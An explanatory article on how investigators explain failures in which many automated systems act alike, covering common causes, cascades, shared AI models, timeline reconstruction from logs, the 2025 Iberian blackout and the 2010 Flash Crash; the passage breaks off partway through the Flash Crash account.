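# How investigators explain failures in which many automated systems respond alike

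## What counts as a coordinated failure

A coordinated failure is an event in which many automated systems act in the same harmful way within a short period, whether or not they communicate. The systems may be trading programs, generators, driverless taxis or AI agents (programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions through software tools). Well-known cases include the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in well under an hour, and the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025, when generating plants disconnected in quick succession. To explain why so many systems responded alike, investigators take much of their method from reliability engineers, epidemiologists and financial economists, who had all faced versions of the problem before.

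The word "coordinated" describes only the pattern of many systems responding alike. It does not imply that the systems exchanged messages or that anybody wanted the outcome. Maximilian Goehmann, a doctoral researcher at the London School of Economics and the subject of LSE's *AI and the stock market* (2025), describes the programs in the Flash Crash as having similar settings and triggering each other while "operating without coordination". The crash still counts as a coordinated failure because the programs responded alike.

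How short the period must be depends on the systems. NERC, North America's grid-reliability body, sets rules for power-line owners' outage reports in its *Transmission Availability Data System Data Reporting Instructions* (2025), under which a single event covers outages that typically occur within a minute of each other. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no fixed interval. For a common-cause failure, it requires that components fail close enough together to put the success of their task in doubt, so two pumps that fail hours apart may qualify if a plant needed one of them to run all day. The NRC also requires a single shared cause, so an analyst must determine the cause before the event counts. The definition of a coordinated failure does not specify a cause, because investigators know only the pattern when an inquiry begins.

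### Five explanations for one minute of selling

Suppose fifty automated sellers, each run by a different firm, all sell the same share within one minute and the price falls sharply. At least five explanations fit these facts.

A component or supplier that the systems share may have failed. For instance, if a mapping company mistakenly deletes a bridge, every delivery robot that uses its map halts at the river. In the sellers' case, the cause might be a shared price feed that sent a false price. An investigator would look in the sellers' logs for a price that the exchange never recorded and check whether sellers with a different feed carried on as usual.

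With AI agents, the shared component is often the model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to a second. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. Some of these joint failures could be the first agent's errors passing to the second. Stronger evidence that the shared model matters is that the association weakened significantly when the second agent ran on a different model. Choosing that model from another vendor made no significant further difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives shared tools as another route to joint failure, and adds that evidence from deployed systems remains limited.

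Separate systems with similar rules may instead have received the same input and responded alike without any of them malfunctioning. On a hot afternoon, thermostats from ten manufacturers, all of which start cooling at 26 degrees, switch on together and overload the street's transformer. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call the human version "spurious herding", in which investors with similar problems and the same information make similar choices. For example, a rise in interest rates may lead many of them to sell shares. This explanation becomes more likely for the fifty sellers if the logs contain genuine news, correctly received, and if the fifty programs came from different suppliers and each had a rule to sell on that news. The order of the sales should then depend on the speed of each program, regardless of which others had already sold.

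A failed feed and a genuine announcement are both common causes, meaning conditions that act on several systems directly and make them fail together. The coupling factor, which lets one cause affect them all, is the shared supplier in the first case and the similar rules in the second. A vendor can repair the failed feed, but the second case needs a different remedy because the announcement itself can't be repaired.

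In a cascade, some systems respond in ways that change conditions and trigger other systems. One warehouse robot stops for a fallen box, the robot behind it stops because it can't get past, and soon every robot in the aisle has stopped. Among the sellers, the first sale would push the price down to the second seller's threshold, the second sale would push it down to the third's, and so on.

Timing helps distinguish a cascade from a common cause. The CDC, the US public-health agency, teaches outbreak investigators to use a graph of when each patient fell ill to infer how a disease spreads. If everyone caught it from one meal, cases climb quickly to a single peak, and most fall within one incubation period. If it passes from person to person, the graph shows successively taller peaks, each one incubation period after the last. For the sellers, reaction time corresponds to the incubation period.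 If each program takes about two seconds to act on a new price, forty-odd sales within two seconds of an announcement point to a common cause, while growing waves of sales two seconds apart point to a cascade.

The CDC warns that real curves rarely fit these shapes exactly, and that overlapping waves can obscure later peaks. Long exposure to a single source also produces a gradual rise in cases and sometimes a plateau, as contaminated peanut butter did in the United States in 2008. A feed that kept transmitting bad prices for the whole minute could likewise cause a gradual rise in selling, so a drawn-out minute of selling does not prove a cascade.

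Cascades among AI agents can also begin without a visible error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into messages between agents. Across 29,000 runs, 21% of the failures gave no immediate signal, so an investigator who starts from the first visible error may be starting well after the failure began. With faulty messages, agents in a chain or a hierarchy succeeded on only about 3% of tasks, while agents in a flat network, where evidence could travel by another path, succeeded on 53%.

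Systems may also have learned or agreed to act together. For example, the pricing programs of two petrol stations might, after months of trial and error, raise prices together because each has learned that the other will follow. Most of the evidence for this explanation dates from before the event. Investigators would look for messages between the fifty firms, signs that the programs had adapted to one another, or earlier occasions when the same fifty sold together with no news and no prior fall in the price. Sellers with an understanding can act without waiting for the price to move, as they would have to in a cascade.

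The timing may also be chance. For example, three driverless buses might stop in the road on the same morning, one with a flat tyre, one with a dead battery and one with a jammed door. If fifty trading programs sold in the same minute, logs showing fifty unrelated reasons would favour chance, but its plausibility also depends on how many programs are in the market and how often they sell. If 5,000 programs each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of selling in any given minute, fifty sales a minute is the average. If the average is five and the programs act independently, the probability of fifty or more sales in a given minute is below one in 10³¹. A probability that low rules out independence at the assumed rate, but it doesn't show what happened instead. The calculation also depends on using the right average. Many programs sell at the close of trading every day, so an average over the whole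 day is wrong for the last minute.

### How much the pattern can prove

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this kind of reasoning its standard form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out, two events A and B are correlated when they occur together more often than their separate rates would predict:

p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B)

On Reichenbach's principle, that happens because A causes B, or B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. A common cause has a statistical signature. Once the analyst takes C into account, the correlation disappears:

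p(A and B, given C) = p(A, given C) × p(B, given C)

Reichenbach said that C "screens off" A from B. If two of the fifty sellers still tend to sell together when the analyst compares only minutes with the same news, the news doesn't fully explain why. There is either a second shared cause or some link between the two sellers.

The principle concerns repeated patterns, however, and an investigator often has only a single event. Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady fall ill together more often than chance predicts, because they usually eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the restaurant serves tainted food one night in ten. Tainted food makes each actor ill with probability 0.8, and on other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. The probability that both are ill is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073, against 0.029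 if the illnesses were independent. On a night when both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.064 / 0.073, or about 88%. So on roughly one such night in eight, the food was not tainted and the two illnesses were a coincidence. Similarly, an investigator who knows that the fifty sellers share an unreliable price feed still has to show that the feed failed in that particular minute.

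Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may be impossible in practice to tell copying from a common response using trading data. They reserve "herding" for copying. By their definition, an investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others had decided, but holds back on finding that they declined. Prices and holdings don't show what she would have done without that knowledge. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) made a similar complaint about earlier studies, which interpreted clusters of trades as herd behaviour.

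When copying does occur, the number of people who make the same choice is weak evidence that the choice is right. In a model that Bikhchandani and Sharma describe, investors decide one after another, each with a private signal and a view of the earlier decisions. Once one choice leads by two, every later investor follows it regardless of their own signal. If each signal is right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice 43.4% of the time, only slightly less often than the 45% for one investor acting alone.

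Whether a seller would have sold without the others is easier to test for a program than for a person. If a firm has kept the code and the inputs, an investigator can rerun its program with the news left in and the effects of the other forty-nine sellers' trades removed. If the program still sells, its decision to sell did not depend on those trades. This test is harder with AI agents because the same input can lead to different actions on different runs.

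### Triggers and the conditions behind them

Many real events fit more than one explanation. In an example from NERC, lightning strikes two power lines in the same corridor, and both go out almost at once. NERC classes these as "common mode" outages, which "are not consequences of each other". In a variant of the example, a circuit breaker on one of the lines also fails, and two further lines go out as a result. Those are "dependent mode" outages, the grid engineer's term for the later outages in a cascade. This second event includes both a common cause and a cascade, so an inquiry that chose only one explanation would be wrong.

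The lightning is the trigger, the event that starts the failure. The shared corridor is the coupling factor. If the breaker had been defective for months, that defect was a latent condition, a weakness that did no harm until the trigger occurred. The NRC's criteria cover latent conditions by including components that have not yet failed but have deficiencies that would have made them fail on demand.

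Counterfactuals help show what each factor contributed. Without the lightning, all four lines would have stayed in service that night. If the breaker had been sound, the grid would have lost two lines instead of four. If the first two lines had run in separate corridors, it would have lost one line or three, depending on which of the two the lightning struck. The trigger is usually the least useful place to look for a remedy, since there will be other storms.

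This way of reasoning can go wrong when two factors are each sufficient. Suppose the fifty sellers received a false price and real bad news in the same second, and either alone would have made them sell. Removing only one would not have prevented the selling, so an investigator who tested the factors one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused it.

### Why fifty clean reports can miss the cause

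Suppose each of fifty firms examines its own selling program. Each program was set to sell if the price fell by about 3%, and each sold when the price fell that far. All fifty firms correctly report no malfunction. The damage came from having so many programs with nearly the same threshold in one market, a property of the group that no single firm had the data to see.

NERC uses the term "normal clearing" for power grid outages in which protective equipment works as designed and disconnects what it should. Such an outage can still take out several lines or transformers together.

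*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly argues that interaction between AI agents makes some familiar failures more or less likely and introduces others that no agent has on its own, so tests of single agents can miss them. Reconstructing an event can also be hard because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the information needed may be scattered across the agents involved, with no single complete record.

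Testing agents separately can also make a backup seem more reliable than it is. If two agents each fail on 10% of missions, an operator who multiplies the rates will expect both to fail on 1%. But if they fail together as often as the same-model agents that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested, both will fail on about 9.5%. Testing either agent alone gives a 10% failure rate in both cases, so an operator who relies on the second agent as a backup has no warning.

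Investigators studying the group need to establish what happened and in what order, since a system can't have triggered another that acted before it. They also need to identify what the affected systems shared and compare them with the unharmed systems, because a feature common to both groups explains little by itself. Finally, they need to determine what would have prevented the outcome, which depends on the explanation. A plausibility check on incoming prices would have stopped fifty sellers from acting on a false feed, but not from reacting to a genuine announcement. In that case, a brief trading halt or a wider spread of thresholds might have helped.

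## Rebuilding the sequence of events from time-stamped records

Investigators build a sequence of events, a time-stamped list of what each system did. Each generator, trading program or robotaxi keeps its own log, timed by its own clock, and many recorders eventually overwrite old entries. The blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a useful case because much of the explanation depends on the order of events and investigators never obtained some of the records.

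### From scattered logs to one list

Investigators first ask every operator to copy its logs before the equipment overwrites them. They include operators whose systems were unharmed, because they will later compare those systems with the affected ones. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the expert panel that investigated the Iberian blackout wanted grid companies and power producers to rehearse delivering standardised data within 24 hours of a major event.

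The investigators then convert every record to one clock. Spain was an hour ahead of Portugal that day, so 12:33 in Madrid was 11:33 in Lisbon. If a plant's clock is 300 milliseconds fast, they subtract 300 milliseconds from each of its entries. They can find the offset between two clocks by comparing the times recorded for an event that reached both sites almost at once, such as a sudden voltage dip.

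When they merge the logs, careful investigators keep each entry's original time, source and likely error so someone can undo a wrong correction later. They also mark the gaps. An empty stretch of log may mean that nothing happened or that the recorder failed, and anyone who can't tell which will probably assume nothing happened.

Some unrecorded events can be estimated from their effect on another instrument. On a power grid, the most useful measurement is frequency, the number of times per second that the alternating current completes a cycle (50 in Europe). When a plant drops out, the remaining generators make up the shortfall from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. To a first approximation,

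missing power = 2 × E × (rate of fall in frequency) / 50

where E is the energy stored in the rotating machines. If they hold 150 gigawatt-seconds and the frequency falls at 0.2 hertz per second, about 1.2 gigawatts has gone. The calculation gives the size of the loss but doesn't identify the plants.

Investigators establish the timeline before the causes, because an investigator who settles on a cause early will be tempted to read every doubtful timing in its favour. The Iberian panel followed this order. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission-grid operators, set up the panel two weeks after the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) explains that the panel published a factual report with the timeline in October 2025 and only then turned to root causes, on which it reported in March 2026.

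### Ordering events with imperfect clocks

Corrections never remove all of a clock's error. Suppose each clock may still be wrong by up to d in either direction. Event A has the recorded time a, and event B has a later recorded time b. The latest that A can really have happened is a + d, and the earliest that B can have happened is b − d. A certainly came first only if

a + d < b − d, or equivalently b − a > 2d.

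The factor of two covers the worst case, in which one clock is slow by d and the other is fast by d.

Two solar plants' logs might show them disconnecting 40 milliseconds apart, with each clock accurate to within 50 milliseconds. The recorded gap would have to exceed 100 milliseconds to establish the order. Here, the plant with the later entry may have disconnected up to 140 milliseconds after the other, or up to 60 milliseconds before it. The recorded order is still more likely to be correct. If the two clock errors are independent and evenly spread across their range, and there is no other evidence about the order, the probability is about 82%. A cascade reconstructed from many such inferences is much less certain than any one of them.

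Investigators can order two entries from the same clock even if the clock is wrong, since a constant error shifts both equally. They can also use physical facts to order events when the time stamps aren't accurate enough. If a plant connects to the grid through only one transformer, the disconnection of that transformer explains why the plant stopped delivering power. Reaction times also help, because a relay that needs 100 milliseconds to act can't have been responding to something that happened 30 milliseconds earlier.

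### Voltage, reactive power and overvoltage protection

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a circuit. Spain's main transmission lines nominally run at 400 kilovolts (kV), but the voltage drifts above and below that and differs from place to place. Excessive voltage damages equipment, so power plants have overvoltage protection, a relay that disconnects the plant when the voltage stays above a threshold for longer than a set delay. The threshold and the delay together are the plant's protection setting. Engineers call this automatic disconnection a trip.

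Operators control voltage largely through reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows into the magnetic and electric fields of equipment and back out during each cycle without doing useful work. Reactive power is the measure of this exchange. Its unit is the megavar (Mvar), while the active power that runs motors and lamps is measured in megawatts (MW). Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that supplies reactive power raises it.

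A power line supplies reactive power whenever it is energised, and absorbs more of it as it carries more current. Voltage therefore tends to be high when lines are lightly loaded. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), says this is to be expected on a sunny day, when local solar panels meet demand that would otherwise draw power through the transmission network.

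When a power plant that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises because the absorption stops and the lines that carried the plant's output now carry less power. An overvoltage relay that protects a plant by disconnecting it can therefore make the overvoltage worse for nearby plants.

### The morning of 28 April

Voltage in Spain had been unsteady since about nine o'clock. Shortly after 10:30, part of the 400 kV network briefly came close to 435 kV, the upper limit in Spain, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Between 11:04 and 11:09 the voltage climbed by about 30 kV at some substations. Railway transformers at two substations in Zaragoza province disconnected, although the transmission voltage was within its limits. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, described this in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System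 the 28th of April 2025* (2025) as a possible prelude to the later disconnections.

At 12:03, power and voltage began to swing back and forth about 0.63 times a second. The panel traced the swings to a converter in southern Spain. A converter is the electronic equipment that links a solar plant or similar source to the grid. At 12:19, slower swings followed, in which whole regions of the European grid moved against each other.

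The Spanish and French operators took measures they had agreed in advance. They connected extra lines, cut exports and set the direct-current link between the two countries to constant power. The swings died away, but the voltage rose because the extra lines supplied reactive power and the lower exports left the network more lightly loaded.

The swings had also lowered the voltage, to 375 kV in places, and Red Eléctrica had responded by disconnecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:22, as the voltage recovered, it began reconnecting reactors. It also looked for a conventional power station in the south that could help control the voltage, but the gas plant it chose needed an hour and a half to start.

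### The last 84 seconds

The panel began its detailed timeline at 12:32:00, when the 400 kV network was below 420 kV and had no notable swings. Over the next 48 seconds, the voltage climbed and large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. In roughly the same minute, output from smaller wind and solar generators on the local distribution networks fell by another 208 MW, and those networks drew about 317 MW more from the transmission grid.

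At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 MW of wind, solar and solar-thermal output. Its relay had detected overvoltage on the lower-voltage side, which nominally runs at 220 kV. The 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, well within the Spanish limit. The plants behind the transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power, and after the trip the voltage at the substation rose to 424 kV. Modern Power Systems reports that some of the generating units behind the transformer shut down because it had tripped, so their shutdowns belong after the trip in the sequence, even if their clocks recorded earlier times.

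About 19 seconds later, at 12:33:16, two sites near Badajoz disconnected 360 milliseconds apart, with 582 MW and 145 MW, or 727 MW in all. From 12:33:17 another 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnected across five provinces in well under a second. Red Eléctrica had identified 834 MW of that last loss by June 2025, in six steps:

| Recorded time | Plants | Output lost | Gap since the previous trip |
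|---|---|---|---|
| 12:33:17.368 | Three wind farms, Segovia | 23 MW | |
| 12:33:17.448 | Solar generation, Badajoz | 118 MW | 80 ms |
| 12:33:17.475 | Wind farm and solar plant, Huelva | 34 MW | 27 ms |
| 12:33:17.708 | Link to a collector substation, Seville | 550 MW | 233 ms |
| 12:33:17.908 | Solar plant, Cáceres | 37.5 MW | 200 ms |
| 12:33:17.948 | Solar plant, Badajoz | 72 MW | 40 ms |

If all these clocks were accurate to within 50 milliseconds, the Seville trip certainly came after the three above it and before the two below it. Segovia tripped before Huelva, since 107 milliseconds separate them. But the 118 MW in Badajoz could have tripped before, between or after those two, and investigators could not tell from these times whether the Cáceres plant or the 72 MW plant in Badajoz tripped first.

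The order of the large losses is much more certain. The shortest gap, between the second Badajoz site at 12:33:16.820 and the Segovia wind farms, is 548 milliseconds. Both clocks would need to be wrong by at least 274 milliseconds, in opposite directions, to reverse that order. For Granada and Badajoz, the errors would have to exceed nine seconds.

By 12:33:19 the Iberian grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic schemes in Spain and Portugal began to disconnect pumps and customers. Their designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation, in which cutting demand stops the fall in frequency. The frequency was falling, but cutting demand also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further.

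ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, puts the loss of all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco at 12:33:21. The panel's earlier timeline gives more precise times, with the Morocco link tripping on low frequency at 12:33:20.473 and the lines to France tripping on loss of synchronism at 12:33:21.535. The direct-current link was lost last, at 12:33:23.960. It had kept sending 1,000 MW to France while Spain ran short of power.

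The time of the blackout depends on how it is defined. Red Eléctrica puts the collapse at 12:33:24 and the fall in the 400 kV grid's voltage to below 1 kV at 12:33:27.3, while the Spanish government puts zero voltage at 12:33:30. More than 50 million people lost electricity, and parts of Spain were without it for as long as 16 hours.

### The panel's root-cause tree

A root-cause tree is a diagram that traces an outcome back to its causes. The analyst writes the outcome at the top and the conditions that produced it underneath, then does the same for each condition, usually stopping at conditions somebody could change. Each connection is a causal claim, so it needs support from physics, test results or simulations as well as the right order in time.

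The panel's tree puts the frequency collapse and the separation from the rest of Europe below the blackout. Below those is the cascade of overvoltage disconnections, and below that are the fast rise in voltage and the conditions that allowed it.

One of those conditions was a narrow margin between permitted voltage and disconnection voltage. The harmonised European range for these networks is 380 to 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The grid could therefore run within its rules at a voltage where some plants were allowed to disconnect. Red Eléctrica argued in 2025 that these figures were minimum requirements and that owners should have set their relays higher, typically by more than 2%, with a delay. It also cited a 2020 ministerial order that requires plants on the 400 kV network to withstand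 brief spikes of up to 480 kV.

Renewable plants, meanwhile, did not react to voltage. They operated at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their active power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate what this did in the last minute before the Granada trip. At a power factor of 0.98, the ratio is

tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.203

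or about one megavar for every five megawatts. When the large plants reduced their output by 500 MW, they stopped absorbing roughly 100 Mvar, just when the grid needed them to absorb more. In operating this way, the plants were following Spanish rules. UKERC points out that renewable plants are capable of supporting the voltage but that nobody had required it, and that the grid operator was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

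Conventional plants such as gas and nuclear stations had to help control the voltage, and some gave less support than required. The rule required a plant's reactive power to match a reference value at least 75% of the time. The panel's slides give the 75% as a share of time, although pv magazine reported it as a share of the required output. A plant could therefore miss the reference throughout the worst minute of the year and still comply. The rule also set no standard for how fast a plant should respond and no financial penalty for missing the 75%.

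Manual switching limited how much shunt reactors could help. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to decide on and connect each of the other reactors by hand, including some they had disconnected minutes earlier when the swings pulled the voltage down. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's judgement that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

The panel also found many protection settings that broke the requirements or didn't suit the grid. Some relays had thresholds below the required limit, and some tripped without a delay to let a brief spike pass. According to Red Eléctrica (2026), at least nine disconnections were improper because the transmission voltage was still within its limits.

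The relay doesn't always measure the transmission voltage, however. Many renewable plants share a collector substation, which gathers their output at 220 kV and passes it through a transformer to the 400 kV grid. Operators can adjust the ratio between the two sides in steps called taps. Red Eléctrica infers that the taps were still set for the low voltages of half an hour earlier, so the 220 kV side went too high while the 400 kV side was normal. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, also puts the overvoltage on the 220 kV side, but attributes it to fast changes on the 400 kV side. The cause affects who is to blame, because plant owners are responsible for slow taps and the grid operator is largely responsible for an unstable 400 kV grid. Each explanation suits its source, since Red Eléctrica runs the grid and the utilities Iberdrola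 and Endesa paid for EPRI's work.

### Why similar settings made the cascade worse

The thin margin and the low relay thresholds were coupling factors because they meant many plants would disconnect at nearly the same voltage. Each disconnection then raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect in a cascade.

A small example shows how the two combined. Suppose five plants disconnect at 431, 432, 433, 434 and 435 kV, and each disconnection adds 1.5 kV. When the voltage reaches 431 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 432.5 kV. The second plant then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 434 kV and causes the third and fourth to disconnect. The voltage is now 437 kV, so the fifth disconnects too.

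If the thresholds were 4 kV apart, at 431, 435, 439 kV and so on, the first disconnection would again bring the voltage to 432.5 kV, but the next plant would stay connected and the cascade would end. It would also end after one plant if the thresholds were close together but disconnections did not affect the voltage.

In Spain the thresholds were not so evenly spaced, and the effect of each trip depended on location. But the Granada trip alone raised the voltage at its substation by about 6 kV, and the margin between Spain's operating limit and the sustained voltage that plants had to withstand was at most 5 kV. Spreading the thresholds out, as in the example, would help only if the lowest stayed safely above the operating limit. Otherwise the most sensitive plants would disconnect more often.

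### What the records left out

In October 2025 the panel could not explain either of the Badajoz trips or most of the trips in the following second. By March 2026 it had more data, but gaps remained. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that some plant owners said they had no fault recordings, the short, detailed traces that protective equipment stores when it acts. Infobae's *La CNMC abre expedientes sancionadores por posibles infracciones durante el apagón* (2026) reports that the panel also lacked precise information on the settings at which plants had disconnected. An investigator needs both the recording and the setting to tell whether a relay acted too early or responded correctly to a high voltage inside the plant.

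The voltage at the first Badajoz site at the moment of the trip is uncertain. The panel's factual report gave 435.4 kV for the 400 kV grid, just above the Spanish limit. This figure came from a phasor measurement unit, which calculates voltage from a short stretch of the waveform, so a value stamped with the time of the trip can include some of what happened just afterwards. The panel warned that the lost generation might already have affected the figure. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) gives the last readings from the slower control-room system as 434.0 kV where the plants' line joined the substation and about 430 kV on the substation's main conductors. Whether the grid was within its limits when the plants disconnected may therefore depend on a difference of 1.4 kV and perhaps a few hundredths of a second.

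The panel also wrote that "not all data is time-synchronised with sufficient accuracy" to determine the exact order of events that happened close together. It added that some trips might be missing from its list.

Estimates based on frequency suggest that some of the lost generation was not identified. For the final group of trips, the panel identified 928 MW, but the fall in frequency implied a loss of more than 1,100 MW. Red Eléctrica had earlier identified 834 MW, compared with an implied loss of about 1,150 MW. The panel therefore accounted for almost 100 MW more, but perhaps 200 MW was still not traced to any plant.

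Small solar installations are the largest gap in the records. The distribution companies had no production data for generators below 1 MW, most of which are on rooftops. All the panel knew about their behaviour came from manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. pv magazine reports that two manufacturers volunteered aggregate data, which showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the transmission voltage rose. The two companies were not selected to be representative, so scaling their figures up to the whole country involves some guesswork.

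The missing data also makes it unclear why the distribution networks drew an extra 317 MW in the minute before the Granada trip. Red Eléctrica attributed this to the loss of small generators. The panel left open whether small generators had dropped out, demand had really increased, or both. A real increase in demand is plausible because many appliances use more power at higher voltage.

### Which conclusions depend on the missing records

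The finding of an overvoltage cascade is well supported even without the missing recordings. Gouverneur presents maps of the voltage across the grid just after each of the three groups of trips. The maps are based on measurements from the Spanish, Portuguese and French grid operators' instruments, so the gaps in the plants' logs don't affect them. The measurements show the voltage rising as generation was lost, and the physics of reactive power explains this rise. No reasonable clock error would change the order of the three groups.

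The link between Granada and Badajoz is weaker. Red Eléctrica describes the voltage at the main Badajoz substation as nearly steady between the two events, and gives this as its reason for using slower control-room readings there. The Badajoz trips came 19 seconds after the Granada trip, too late to be an immediate response to it. A relay with a long delay, a slow change inside the plants or a fault unconnected with Granada could explain the gap. The missing recordings might have shown which explanation was right. Whatever their cause, the Badajoz trips removed 727 MW and the reactive absorption that went with it, and the next group of trips followed about half a second later.

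Within that last group, the records can't establish which plants caused others to trip. Some may have tripped in response to Badajoz rather than to one another. This uncertainty matters to an owner accused of disconnecting too early, but much less to the choice of remedy, since the panel recommended checking protection settings across the whole fleet.

Rooftop solar's contribution remains the least certain part of the account. Small generators probably disconnected and added to the rise in voltage, but investigators can't determine their exact share from the records.

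The missing records have less bearing on whether the grid had too little inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating machines to keep turning at the same speed. UKERC quotes the panel's finding, from simulations, that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with significantly higher inertia. A few more unexplained trips would only add to the losses that the extra inertia had to withstand.

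Responsibility is harder to settle, and better records would not settle it entirely. Red Eléctrica cites simulations in the final report in which the blackout does not happen if certain conventional plants absorb more reactive power. Power Magazine reports more generally that larger reactive margins could have prevented the cascade. Reactors connected in time or renewable plants that responded to voltage could also have supplied some of that margin. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout* that Spain's energy regulator also found several causes and opened disciplinary proceedings against companies across the sector. When several conditions combine to cause a failure, removing any one of them may prevent it. A grid operator can therefore show that better performance by the power plants would have prevented the blackout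 without showing that its own decisions made no difference.

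## Trading records and the disputed causes of the 2010 Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6% in less than five minutes, then recovered most of the loss in about 15 minutes. Investigators had far better records than the panel that studied the Iberian blackout. For the futures market where the fall began, they could see the order of all trades and which accounts bought and sold in each one. They still disagree about the cause, and partly about what "cause" means.

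The contract traded in that market is the E-mini, which is worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index, or about $56,000 that afternoon. The E-mini trades only on one electronic exchange in Chicago, run by the company CME, so one set of records covers the whole market. Trading in the shares themselves was split among many venues.

### What the audit trail holds

An exchange publishes the price and size of each trade but not who made it. An audit trail also records when each order was placed and which account placed it. CME supplies this data to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study of the crash, uses the data to examine every regular trade in the main E-mini contract on 6 May and the three days before. The four economists who wrote it had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors.

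Each record gave the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity and the time to the nearest second. A sequence number put the trades within each second in order, which largely removed the problem of clock error. An order number let the economists reassemble an order that had been filled in several pieces. Another field marked which side's order was already waiting in the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders, and which side accepted the waiting price. Economists call the accepting side "aggressive". An aggressive sale uses up a waiting offer to buy, so the field helps show whose sales were depleting those offers.

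The data did not include orders that never executed, so a trader who placed a thousand sell orders and cancelled them all would not appear. This omission matters for one of the disputes below. The records are also confidential. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues warned that other researchers would probably never validate the results independently. They wrote that the CFTC had closed academic access to the relevant data after the first results came out.

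### Sorting the accounts by behaviour

E-mini traders have no official roles, so the economists sorted accounts by what they did. They looked first for intermediaries, traders who buy and sell all day but hold little at any moment. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three earlier days. Its holding at the end of the day could average no more than 5% of the volume it traded, and its holdings during the day had to stay close to that final level. The 16 busiest intermediaries became the "high-frequency traders", called fast traders here, and the rest became "market makers". The study's December 2010 draft, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), also titled *The Flash Crash*, gives the size of each class on the day of the crash:

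| Class | How an account qualified | Accounts on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 busiest intermediaries | 16 |
| Market makers | The other intermediaries | 179 |
| Fundamental buyers | Ended the day with net purchases of at least 15% of their own volume | 1,263 |
| Fundamental sellers | Ended the day with net sales of at least 15% of their own volume | 1,276 |
| Small traders | Traded fewer than 10 contracts | 6,880 |
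| Opportunistic traders | Everybody else | 5,808 |

That makes 15,422 accounts. The 16 fast traders, about one account in a thousand, accounted for 29% of the day's volume.

The economists identified intermediaries from their trading on 3 to 5 May and kept them in that class for 6 May, regardless of how they traded that day. This avoids a circular result. If intermediaries had to have small holdings on 6 May, any account that built up large holdings during the crash would be excluded, and the remaining intermediaries would appear unaffected.

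The fundamental classes don't have this protection, because the economists defined them by each day's own trading. By definition, fundamental sellers sold more than they bought on 6 May, but it is informative that so much of their selling fell within 13 minutes.

The cutoffs are a matter of judgement, and Kirilenko and colleagues say another market might need different ones. They cite a separate machine-learning analysis that used no fixed cutoffs and found broadly similar groups. The classes still describe behaviour rather than motive, so an "opportunistic" account might belong to an arbitrageur, a news trader or someone who changed their mind.

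### From the sell order to the halt

The official report is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. Its account of the E-mini drew partly on an early version of the economists' study, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it already owned. Later accounts identify the company as Waddell & Reed. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

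Fast traders and other intermediaries bought some of the contracts, and fundamental buyers bought more. Arbitrageurs, who profit when two things that should have the same price drift apart, also bought the cheaper futures and sold shares or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market.

Fast traders don't keep what they buy for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, competing with the fund's program. The E-mini and SPY each fell about 3% in those three minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the staff findings.

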